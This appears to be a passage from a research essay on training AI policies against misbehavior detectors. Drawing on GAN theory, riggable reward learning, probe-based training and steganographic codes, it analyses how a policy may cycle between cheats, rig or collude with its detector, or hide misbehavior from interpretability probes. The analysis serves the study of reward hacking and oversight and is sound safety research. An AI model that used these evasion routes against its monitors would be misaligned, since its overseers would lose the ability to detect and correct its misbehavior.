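*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) had to set these speeds for a reinforcement-learning policy that plays chords. A discriminator trained alongside the policy rewards realistic chords. The reward changes as the discriminator learns, which destabilized training. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator therefore gets one update for every five policy updates, a ratio meant to roughly match how fast the two learn. There is less room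 to adjust the speed of a misbehavior detector that depends on human labels, since it cannot learn faster than the labels arrive.

### Cycling between kinds of cheating

The Dirac-GAN can also describe a quarantine. Suppose the coding policy can cheat either by rewriting run_tests() or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Let $\theta$ measure how far the policy leans toward rewriting over hard-coding, and let $\psi$ measure how much more strongly the detector flags rewriting than hard-coding. The penalty changes the policy to lower $\psi\theta$, while correct labels change the detector to raise it. These are the Dirac-GAN's equations, so the policy swings back and forth between the two ways of cheating.

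At the equilibrium at zero, the policy mixes both cheats evenly and the detector gives both the same score. A gradient penalty would make the policy and detector converge to that point, but the policy would still be cheating. Convergence is a sensible goal for a GAN because its generator reproduces the real data at equilibrium. In a quarantine, convergence is useful only if the policy converges to honest work.

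That depends on how the detector's misses are spread over time. In the previous section's example, catching half the hacks was enough to make honest work more rewarding than hacking. This still holds if the detector always catches half of each kind of hack. A detector that switches back and forth between two kinds, catching all of one and none of the other, may have the same average catch rate, but at every moment one kind earns its full reward.

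This picture assumes that the detector can become more suspicious of one cheat only by becoming less suspicious of the other. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a standard family of learning rules never settles in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every option some probability. A large enough network could learn to catch both cheats at once, which would remove this reason for cycling, but the cycling can return if the detector forgets how to catch one of them.

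### Forgetting and replay

A GAN's discriminator normally trains on real data and the generator's latest output, so it can forget what it learned about older fakes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, illustrated this with real data in eight clusters around a ring. The generator produced only one cluster until the discriminator learned to reject the excess samples there, then moved to a neighboring cluster. It continued around the ring and eventually returned to the first cluster, which the discriminator no longer rejected. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that on similar data, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real.

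Success could make a quarantine's detector forget in the same way. Once the penalty has driven out test rewriting, new batches contain no examples of it, and further training can overwrite the features that detected it. Rewriting tests would then raise the policy's reward again. The behavior might come back more slowly than in a GAN, because a policy has to sample a behavior before the reward can reinforce it. If the policy became fully honest, the detector would get no examples of misbehavior and could lose everything it had learned.

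Replay mixes old examples into new training batches. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used it in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* to train a network that makes computer-generated eye images look real. Half of the fakes in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a store of its earlier output. A program trained on the resulting images to estimate where an eye is looking had an average error of 7.8 degrees when the image network was trained with replay and 12.2 degrees when it was trained without it.

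Language-model training can use replay too. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained a policy to write answers like an expert's and a critic to pick the expert's answer from a pair. To keep the critic from forgetting, they stored all past answers and sampled from them when training the critic.

Shrivastava and colleagues used a store of fixed size and overwrote random entries, so old entries gradually disappeared. If a store of 10,000 attempts loses 50 at each step, under 1% of the original entries remain after 1,000 steps. Storing every attempt avoids this loss, but under uniform sampling an old kind of hack still makes up a shrinking share of the detector's training data. A designer who knows the kinds of hack can prevent this by sampling each at a fixed rate. Replay also preserves labeling errors, so if someone marks a hack as clean, the detector is repeatedly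 trained to pass it.

Liang and colleagues protected the discriminator's important weights from large changes instead of storing examples, and image and text generation improved. They let this protection fade over time because it could otherwise keep the discriminator too close to a poor early version.

Replay can include past opponents as well as past outputs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. A program evolved against one opponent beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all its predecessors, the programs became more general over the rounds. By analogy, a detector trained only against the latest policy may be just as narrow, though programs fighting in a simulator are very different from monitors reading code.

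### Collapse to narrow behavior

Generators often produce only a few kinds of output, a failure called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that it happens when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator. A policy could collapse in the same way between detector updates by finding one template that the detector accepts and using it for every problem.

A GAN's discriminator eventually penalizes a generator for repeating one template too often. If a template makes up 2% of the real data and 98% of the generator's output, the discriminator's optimal rating for it is $0.02/(0.02+0.98)$, or 0.02, even if each copy is flawless. A misbehavior detector that judges attempts one at a time has no basis for penalizing a harmless template, however often the policy repeats it. Adversarial training against such a detector therefore does not protect against narrow but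 clean behavior. If the template hides a hack that the detector misses, the policy can keep repeating it without penalty until someone labels one of the copies.

### Labels that a quarantine does not get for free

In a GAN, the training code labels each image as real or generated according to where it came from. A new kind of fake therefore gets the correct label even if no person has ever noticed it. A misbehavior detector can't get its labels this way, because the policy produces both the honest programs and the tampered ones.

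Hacks that reviewers wrongly mark as clean do more damage to a detector with a fixed cutoff than to the gate in the previous section, which still caught the labeled share. Suppose reviewers recognize one in five hacks of a certain kind, and the detector has no way to distinguish those from the ones reviewers miss. A perfectly trained detector then rates every such hack 20% likely to be misbehavior, so a 50% cutoff lets them all through. More training or a larger network would not help, since the detector already fits its labels as well as possible.

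One way to recover automatic labels is to train the detector to predict whether the policy wrote an output, rather than whether the output is misbehavior. The music system labels chords from its dataset as positive and the policy's chords as negative, and Cai and colleagues know which answers the experts wrote. This works when imitation is the goal. As a test for cheating, it would penalize an honest solution that no expert had thought of, and it would pass any misbehavior that is as common in the reference data as in the policy's outputs.

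### Opposed and shared objectives

Standard GANs are not quite zero-sum, since the generator's $\log D$ objective is not the exact negative of the discriminator's. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the pure minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest. Training a policy on task reward minus a detector's penalty is even further from a zero-sum game. If the detector is trained on correct labels, its objective aligns with the policy's on honest attempts, because both score better when honest work passes.

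*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how task reward and evasion can trade off. It trains a model called the Hacker to exploit a reward model. The Hacker's reward is the exploitable reward plus $\lambda_A \log A$, where $A$ is an auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, plus a third term that keeps its language plausible. Ignoring the third term and setting $\lambda_A=1$, an exploit that earns one extra point scores higher than an ordinary answer with $A=1$ whenever the exploit's own $A$ is above about 0.37. The Hacker can therefore gain from answers that the auditor rates as more likely exploitative than genuine.

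A gate trained on the task reward has the same objective as the policy. In the two-cheat example, the gate now lowers $\psi\theta$ as the policy does, so one sign in its update changes, giving $\psi' = \psi - h\theta$. Each case in the table starts with an even mix of cheats ($\theta=0$) and a detector somewhat more suspicious of rewriting ($\psi=1$), and runs for 100 steps with $h=0.1$.

| What trains the detector | Policy's lean toward rewriting, θ | Detector's extra suspicion of rewriting, ψ | Pattern |
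|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.8 | −1.4 | Cycling |
| Nothing (frozen) | −10 | 1 | Steady drift to hard-coding |
| The policy's reward | about −6,900 | about 6,900 | Runaway agreement |

When the detector is frozen, the policy games it by moving steadily toward the cheat that the detector treats as less suspicious. With a shared reward, the policy hard-codes outputs while the detector places all its suspicion on rewriting. This is collusion as defined earlier, and it grows from a small initial bias. A real gate's probabilities could not reach such values, but they could go to 0 or 1.

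*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the local dynamics of such games always split into two parts. One part relates to descent on a single function, and the other to motion that conserves a quantity and so tends to circle. The two-cheat game is purely circular when the objectives are opposed and purely descent when they are shared. A colluding pair's reward can therefore rise smoothly, so instability is a poor warning sign for collusion.

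A detector can also learn from both correct labels and the policy's reward. If a fraction $w$ of its update comes from the labels and the rest from the reward, then $\psi' = \psi + h(2w-1)\theta$. When $w$ is above one half, the detector and policy cycle. When it is below one half, they diverge together, only more slowly. At exactly one half, the two signals cancel and the detector does not change. The exact threshold is specific to this toy example, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns more generally that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can stabilize shared errors, and it calls for outside preference data or rigorous adversarial competition to prevent this.

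## Theory: whether blocking the gradient removes the incentive to influence the detector

A stop-gradient keeps the task reward from adjusting a gate's parameters. The policy can still influence a detector that keeps learning during the run, because that detector usually trains on attempts the policy wrote. Different attempts produce a different detector, which then affects the policy's reward.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

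Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an agent that learns what its reward function is while it is also maximizing it. The agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, which produces a complete history $h$. A learning process $\rho$ turns that history into probabilities over candidate reward functions $R$. A policy $\pi$ is then worth

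$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

In the inner sum, the history determines both how well the agent did under each candidate reward function, $R(h)$, and how probable that candidate is, $P(R \mid h,\rho)$. So the agent can raise $V$ by doing well, or by producing histories that make a reward function that is easy to satisfy more probable.

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function, $\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$, is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onward. Otherwise it is riggable. Uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. It means that the environment $\mu$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only supplies evidence about which environment the agent is in:

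$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either reveals the same fact. If the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor", the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse under either reward function.

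Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. They also proved that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the best policy do it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in expectation. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a rich enough set of possible environments has the same expected reward function after every history.

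Unriggability alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward, so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

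### A detector that learns from the policy's attempts

These definitions don't involve gradients. The policy produces attempts, the attempts influence the detector's training data, and the trained detector in turn influences the reward. A stop-gradient leaves all of these steps in place.

In a small invented example, the coding policy manipulates its detector. Reviewers label one tampered program, and the detector trains on that label before being applied to ten more programs. The detector ends up either strict, so that tampering earns 0, or lax, so that tampering earns 1. An honest program earns 0.6 either way. Reviewers recognize plain tampering, but a comment claiming that the new run_tests() fixes a bug fools them. The policy loses 1 point for adding the comment under both reward functions.

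Without the comment, the detector becomes strict, and the policy's best option is to write ten honest programs, which earn 6 points. With the comment, the detector becomes lax, and ten tampered programs earn 10 − 1 = 9, so a policy that maximizes $V$ adds the comment. If the reward function were fixed, the comment would only lower the score. Adding it to ten tampered programs would reduce their score from 10 to 9 under the lax function and from 0 to −1 under the strict one.

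Correct labels do not make a detector unriggable either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reviewers will object to a certain shortcut, and that the detector classifies any kind of program as clean until it has been trained on labeled examples of that kind. If the policy shows the shortcut to the reviewers, the detector learns to assign it a misbehavior probability of either 100% or 0%, with equal chances, so the average is 50%. If the policy never shows it, the probability stays at 0%. An ideal Bayesian learner would stay at 50% without evidence, so the policy would gain nothing on average by withholding it. Ordinary classifiers are not guaranteed to behave this way.

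Armstrong and colleagues saw an agent in a small grid world learn to withhold evidence by not asking its parents whether it should be a banker or a doctor. Both parents would have answered "doctor", but an agent that asked neither still got half credit for the banker reward. It collected the money, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1. An agent whose reward did not depend on asking earned 0.9. The equivalent failure in a quarantine would be a policy that uses a shortcut only on problems that reviewers never sample.

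They propose a fix based on counterfactuals and explain it with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that reward. If someone will write the reward an hour from now, the agent can write its own. But if the instruction refers to what a person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. A frozen detector is like the envelope written an hour ago. Developers could approximate the counterfactual version by training the detector on attempts by a separate policy that never receives the detector's verdicts, though that policy may not produce the hacks that the main one discovers.

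### Whether training finds the incentive

The agents in that theory know how the learning process works and plan around it. GRPO doesn't plan. It credits each attempt with the reward that the current detector allows, and ignores how training on that attempt will later change the detector. Although the incentive exists, GRPO's updates may therefore never train the policy to respond to it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define terms for this situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and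 training would acquire the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise.

One experiment used an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next reward, so a constant cooperator averages 0 per step and a constant defector −0.5. The agent learned to defect when trained with REINFORCE on the immediate reward alone, so it did not act on the incentive to raise its later reward. Misleading a detector has the same structure, with a cost now and a benefit after the detector's next update.

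The learners often came to cooperate after an outer loop called population-based training was added, although each one's own update still ignored the future. This loop runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperation in three of five runs even without an outer loop. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation coincides with good situations and its estimated value is too high.

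Ordinary development also has outer loops. Developers who train with 20 random seeds and keep the run with the highest reward have performed one round of this selection. If each run trained its own detector, they may keep the run whose attempts happened to make its detector lenient. Stopping the gradient inside each run does not affect that choice.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner inherits the consequences of another's actions. This brought cooperation close to the baseline in most versions of the test but did not work well in their simulated news recommender. Developers could apply the idea to a quarantine by training several policies and detectors and rotating which policy is paired with which detector. This would help only if the policies did not all mislead their detectors in the same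 way.

### How errors shape the data that could correct them

The shift can do harm even when the policy has no incentive to cause it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's judgments of the policy's answers, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) applies auto-induced shift to joint training of the reward model and policy. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied answers, the accumulated errors are hard to correct with feedback.

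A jointly trained misbehavior detector with accurate labels should tend to correct its misses but keep its false alarms. A hack that the detector misses earns reward and spreads, so the next round of labels contains many examples that can correct the mistake. An honest technique that the detector wrongly flags becomes rare. If 5% of attempts use the technique, about 50 of every 1,000 labels can correct the error, but after a penalty has cut its share to 0.1%, only about one can. If reviewers overlook the same hacks as the detector, its misses persist too.

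According to Casper and colleagues, collecting fresh labels too often wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They add that this is hard to notice without a labeled validation set from the regions the policy is exploring. Measuring how far the policy has drifted from its starting point and how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees can partly substitute for such a set.

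More labels from an earlier policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original policy's answers is an inconsistent estimator once the policy has changed, so even unlimited data would not lead it to the best model for the new answers. This applies when the model cannot represent the true reward exactly and has to be more accurate on some answers than on others. For example, if a detector could learn only one warning sign and 90% of the hacks in its data rewrote the tests, it would learn to detect rewritten tests and be useless after the policy switched to hard-coding outputs.

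*SAIL* (2024) attributes the shift in the data to a dependence that most online RLHF methods ignore. The policy's answers depend on the reward model, so fitting the reward model also changes the data for the next fit. *SAIL* treats these as nested problems, with reward learning as the outer problem and policy training as the inner one. Methods that ignore the dependence in effect block the gradient through the data, but the data still shift.

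### The case for a detector that never touches training

Much of the practical debate concerns interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations instead of its output. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from two warnings against using such tools in a loss or a reward. In the first, from *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes the thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

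The second comes from Mowshowitz, who in 2025 named training on an interpretability tool's readings "the most forbidden technique." Mowshowitz would train only on the model's outputs and use the tool only to examine how the model produces them. Training on the readings teaches the model to defeat the tool, and developers then lose their means of finding out what the model is doing. On this view, once developers have used a probe as a penalty, they can no longer rely on it to confirm that the misbehavior is gone.

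*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test, and that a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If developers add the test to the loss, the model will pass, but the chance that it is aligned probably stays near 10%. If they instead run the test only at the end, discard failures and try another idea at random, a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned, because aligned and misaligned models pass in equal numbers (0.10 × 0.90 and 0.90 × 0.10). Since 18% of runs pass, developers would need between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes.

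The calculation assumes that the test was not used in the runs. Suppose instead that each run trains its own detector, and that in a third of the misaligned runs the detector becomes so lenient that it passes everything. Misaligned models then pass 40% of the time instead of 10%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 20%.

MacDermott concedes that validation is a weak filter when alignment is rare and tests are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models pass a test only twice as often as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on the post objected that training ideas are not independent draws, since most of them may work or nearly all may fail. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects the sharp division between training and validation signals. It argues that an ordinary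 training objective already contains many signals correlated with alignment, and that some signals are more useful in training and others when held back for validation.

Keeping a signal out of training also takes organizational care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and warns that developers can unintentionally put optimization pressure on held-out properties in many ways. As a fallback, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes keeping the version of the model from before any training on interpretability tools and running the evaluations on it. If a quarantine's detector is active from the first training step, there may be no such version that has also learned the task.

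### Frozen probes and refitted probes

Nanda's defense of research in this area rejects the blanket rule. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy for good behavior, and that whether internal activations are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Gradient descent tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn, so if honest behavior is easy to learn, an imperfect probe is enough as long as fooling it is harder to learn than honesty.

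A commenter on Nanda's post answered that developers must keep a detector in reserve. Developers who train on behavior can still check the chain of thought, and those who train on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior seems to disappear, it may only be hidden, and they have nothing further upstream to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that nonlinear probes might still work when linear ones fail, or a probe for one concept might still work when a probe for another fails.

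Another commenter challenged Nanda's view, described earlier, that a regularly refitted probe is more worrying than a frozen one. The comment lists three outcomes of training against a probe:

- The policy changes its behavior as intended.
- The policy shifts its representations, but a refitted probe can still read them.
- The policy shifts its representations so far that refitting no longer helps.

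The commenter argued that Nanda accepts this gamble once and gives no reason why the third outcome should be more likely after the second has happened, so refitting the probe and continuing should be as good a bet as starting was. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more optimization pressure on whether probes work on the model at all, and will eventually stop them from working.

Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each round has a 50% chance of good behavior, a 45% chance of misbehavior that a fresh detector would find, and a 5% chance of misbehavior that it would miss. A frozen probe is used for one round, so those are its final odds. Refitting whenever a fresh detector would find misbehavior continues until one of the other two outcomes occurs, which is good behavior 91% of the time and hidden misbehavior 9% of the time. The total risk of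 hidden misbehavior nearly doubles, even though the odds are the same in every round. The increase in good behavior fits Nanda's admission that refitting would probably make the technique more effective. But if good behavior had only a 5% chance per round, and hidden misbehavior still had 5%, refitting would end in hidden misbehavior half the time. A later section covers measurements with fresh probes, which give evidence about which case is more realistic.

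The same commenter asked about going further by constantly refitting the probe and letting the gradient flow through the fitting procedure. A policy that merely moves its representations would then gain nothing, because the probe would move with them. Commenters on Byrnes's post discussed a similar scheme and said the model could still evade the probe by encoding the information so that no linear probe can fit it.

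### Leaving the loop open

Byrnes agrees with both warnings for language models and calls straightforward training of this kind almost certainly a very bad idea, but he defends a design based on the human brain. People find it rewarding to believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to learned beliefs. Byrnes argues that beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain, and that prediction errors update beliefs while reward updates desires. He models desires as a function that scores a thought as good or bad.

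A detector in this design reads the beliefs and changes the reward, and the reward updates only the desires. The loop never closes, because no gradient pushes the beliefs toward a form that would mislead the detector. A language model has no such division. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ that writes a text $a$ with activations $h_\theta(a)$, and a probe $q$ with weight $\alpha$, the expected reward after the penalty has the gradient

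$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R^{\text{env}}(a) - \alpha q)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, q(h_\theta(a))\big]$$

These terms correspond to the two routes described earlier. The first term changes which texts the policy writes, and the second changes the activations behind a given text. A reward penalty with no gradient through the probe keeps only the first term.

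*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) argues that blocking the gradient only slows the same optimization, because if some way of lying earns more reward and escapes the probe, reinforcement learning will strengthen it. A commenter replied that a penalty in the reward favors different actions, not different activations behind the same actions. One can rotate all of a model's internal features, and correct every layer that reads or writes them, without changing its output. The commenter is right about the equation's second term, which blocking the gradient removes, and the post is right about the first, which remains. Removing the second term still does not keep a probe accurate, since Wong and colleagues saw representations shift under an ordinary reward penalty.

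In a correction added to his post on 13 February 2026, Byrnes describes a system whose beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that does not. The learning that updates beliefs neither creates nor favors the undetected plan. But if the system happens to carry out that plan, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, and a plan that partly evades the alarm can serve as a step toward one that fully evades it. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because reward cannot directly rewrite the learned structure in the beliefs.

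The undetected plan's initial rarity has little effect on how soon it overtakes honesty. Suppose the plan earns a reward of 1 and honesty earns 0.6, and each training step multiplies a plan's odds by $e^{0.1}$ per point of reward. The undetected plan's odds against honesty then grow by about 4% per step. Starting from 1 attempt in 1,000, it overtakes honesty after about 173 steps. Starting from 1 in 10,000, a rate that the post on detached probes calls unrealistically good for a detector, it needs about 230. These figures are averages, and a real run has to sample the plan before it can reinforce it, so a plan that the policy never samples cannot be reinforced. With 500 attempts per step, a plan at 1 in 10,000 turns up about once every 20 steps.

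One practical way to keep the loop open is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Parekh and Goyal do. This makes the second term zero. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way to retract or correct its own false claims. A separate grader with web search found that the corrections improved over 360 training steps. They conclude that learning the behavior was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say that further optimization might change this. When they used the probe to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections, it did about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests that training had not broken it.

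A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing to create the missing division, so that rewards from interpretability tools update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter was unsure whether such parameters exist in a language model, whether training could create them without hurting performance, and whether the scheme would still indirectly optimize against the tool.

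### What a stopped gradient leaves in place

A stopped gradient can close two of the five paths by which training can weaken a detector's hold on the policy.

| Path | Does a stopped gradient close it? | What else would close it |
|---|---|---|
| The task reward adjusts the detector's or gate's parameters | Yes | Freezing the detector |
| The detector's score directly adjusts the policy's activations | Yes | Reading a frozen copy of the model |
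| Reward reinforces undetected misbehavior that occurs by chance | No | Paying the same reward whatever the verdict |
| The policy's attempts become the detector's training data | No | Freezing the detector, or training it on another policy's attempts |
| Developers choose between runs by their reward | No | Choosing with a detector that had no part in the runs |

Gradient routing already pays the same reward whatever the verdict, which removes the advantage of escaping detection but not the misbehavior itself.

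The path through the data is the hardest to close without losing something. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and the reason to train the detector during the run is to be able to modify it. Better labels close part of the path. If a sealed copy of the unit tests decides whether a program really works, no comment in the program can change the label. But the policy still determines which programs there are to label, so a detector trained on those labels can correctly classify every hack in its training data and still miss one that the policy has not yet tried.

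## Supervised experiments: selectors and predictors that share one loss

Rationale models, which are meant to reveal the reasons for a text classifier's predictions, resemble a gate trained on the task reward. A selector network picks a few words from a text, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are called the rationale because they should be the reason for the prediction. A single loss trains both networks, so the selector is rewarded only for how well the predictor does. These experiments don't include a policy that cheats, but they show what a gate and the network trained with it learn when they share a loss.

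Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design. For a text $x$ with rating $y$, the selector samples a mask $z$ that marks each word with a 1 (selected) or a 0. The predictor then estimates the rating, $\hat y$, from the selected words. The cost is

$$\|\hat y(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The loss penalizes prediction error, each selected word, and each break between selected and unselected words. The penalty on breaks favors whole phrases. The selector is trained without labels for which words are right. Because it samples its choices, training tries several masks and makes those with lower loss more likely, as REINFORCE does.

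The data were reviews from a beer website where users rate appearance, smell and other aspects separately. In about 1,000 reviews, human annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the selector chose came from sentences marked as discussing it, compared with 80.6% for a standard attention model, so a shared loss can produce good selections.

### A code in place of an explanation

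The loss doesn't require good selections, however. The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the answer itself and use its choice of words to pass the answer on. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, named this failure degeneration. In their illustration, the selector picks the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. Four invented reviews show the result:

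| Review | Label | Selected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head is thick . | Positive | . | Positive |
| The head is creamy . | Positive | . | Positive |
| The head is thin . | Negative | The | Negative |
| The head is patchy . | Negative | The | Negative |

Accuracy is perfect and each selection is one word long. But every review contains both "The" and the period, so neither gives a reader any information about the beer. Selecting "thick" would also take one word and produce no error, so the loss would be the same apart from the small penalty for breaks. If the evidence took three words and the penalty were 0.01 per word, honest selection would be penalized 0.03 and the code 0.01, so training would favor the code.

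Something like this happened when the researchers trained the 2016 design on short reviews of appearance alone. The model tended to select color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews open with the color, so a selector can use some colors to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full reviews, so these signals didn't generalize well to new reviews. The paper treats the color words as a sign of degeneration, though a few colors may reflect how much a reviewer liked the beer.

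### Checking the words left out

A code leaves the real evidence in the unselected text. In the table above, a classifier that reads everything except the selected word still gets every review right. The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this fact. A "complement predictor" learns to classify from the unselected words, and the selector pays a penalty if it does too well:

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0)$$

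Here $L_p$ is the predictor's loss, $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss, and $h$ is the gap the designers require between them. When the selector uses the code, both losses are zero and the penalty is $h$. If the selector picks "thick" instead, the remaining text is "The head is .", so the complement predictor can only guess. Then $L_c = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the penalty is zero for any $h$ up to that value.

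The clearest test gave the selector a full-text classifier's predicted label as an extra input, which made a code very easy to learn. Precision is the share of selected words that humans had annotated, and recall is the share of annotated words that the selector finds.

| Measure | Without complement predictor | With complement predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, selecting 10% of words | 87.1% | 86.2% |
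| Precision, selecting 10% of words | 68.4% | 85.7% |
| Recall, selecting 20% of words | 59.6% | 79.4% |
| Complement predictor's accuracy, appearance-only reviews | 85.8% | 73.6% |

Without the remedy, the model was nearly as accurate as a classifier that read the full text (87.6%), but its selections were much worse. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred this degenerate version. The original design, whose selector gets no label, gained less. Its recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2%, and its precision barely changed.

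The complement predictor still scored far above chance (50%), so plenty of evidence stayed outside the selection. The penalty pushes evidence into the selection, but a selector could include that evidence and still signal through the other words it selects. The equivalent check for a quarantine would be a classifier that looks for misbehavior in the material the gate has passed. That check takes more work because it needs misbehavior labels, while the complement predictor uses the ratings that every review already has.

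### One pixel is enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that explain image classifications by picking out the important pixels, again with a jointly trained selector and predictor. Even when one of these methods, L2X, could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time.

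An image has 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. To test whether the pixels themselves were informative, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, never on the selector's choices. Given the same single pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess.

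They also proved that the code is optimal under the joint objective. The best joint solution never selects more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with each selected feature. More training or a better optimizer would therefore bring the selector and predictor closer to a code.

The pattern held on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor and 54.0% with the independent evaluator.

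Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks instead of the selector's choices. Because the predictor no longer adapts to the selector, the two cannot develop a code together, though the selector still adapts to the predictor. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. The remaining gap may mean that the selector exploited some of its predictor's particular mistakes, much as a policy can game a frozen detector. When two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and the next best method had 2.29.

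Jethani and colleagues warn against evaluating a selector by training a new classifier on its output, because the classifier would learn the selector's code. A new detector for a quarantine could fail the same way if it were trained on the gate's decisions about what counts as clean.

### Hidden detail in generated maps

The channel can be too faint for a person to see. CycleGAN is a system that translates between two kinds of image without needing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. A network $F$ turns photographs into maps and a network $G$ turns maps into photographs. Discriminators push each network's output to look real, and both networks share a reconstruction loss:

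$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

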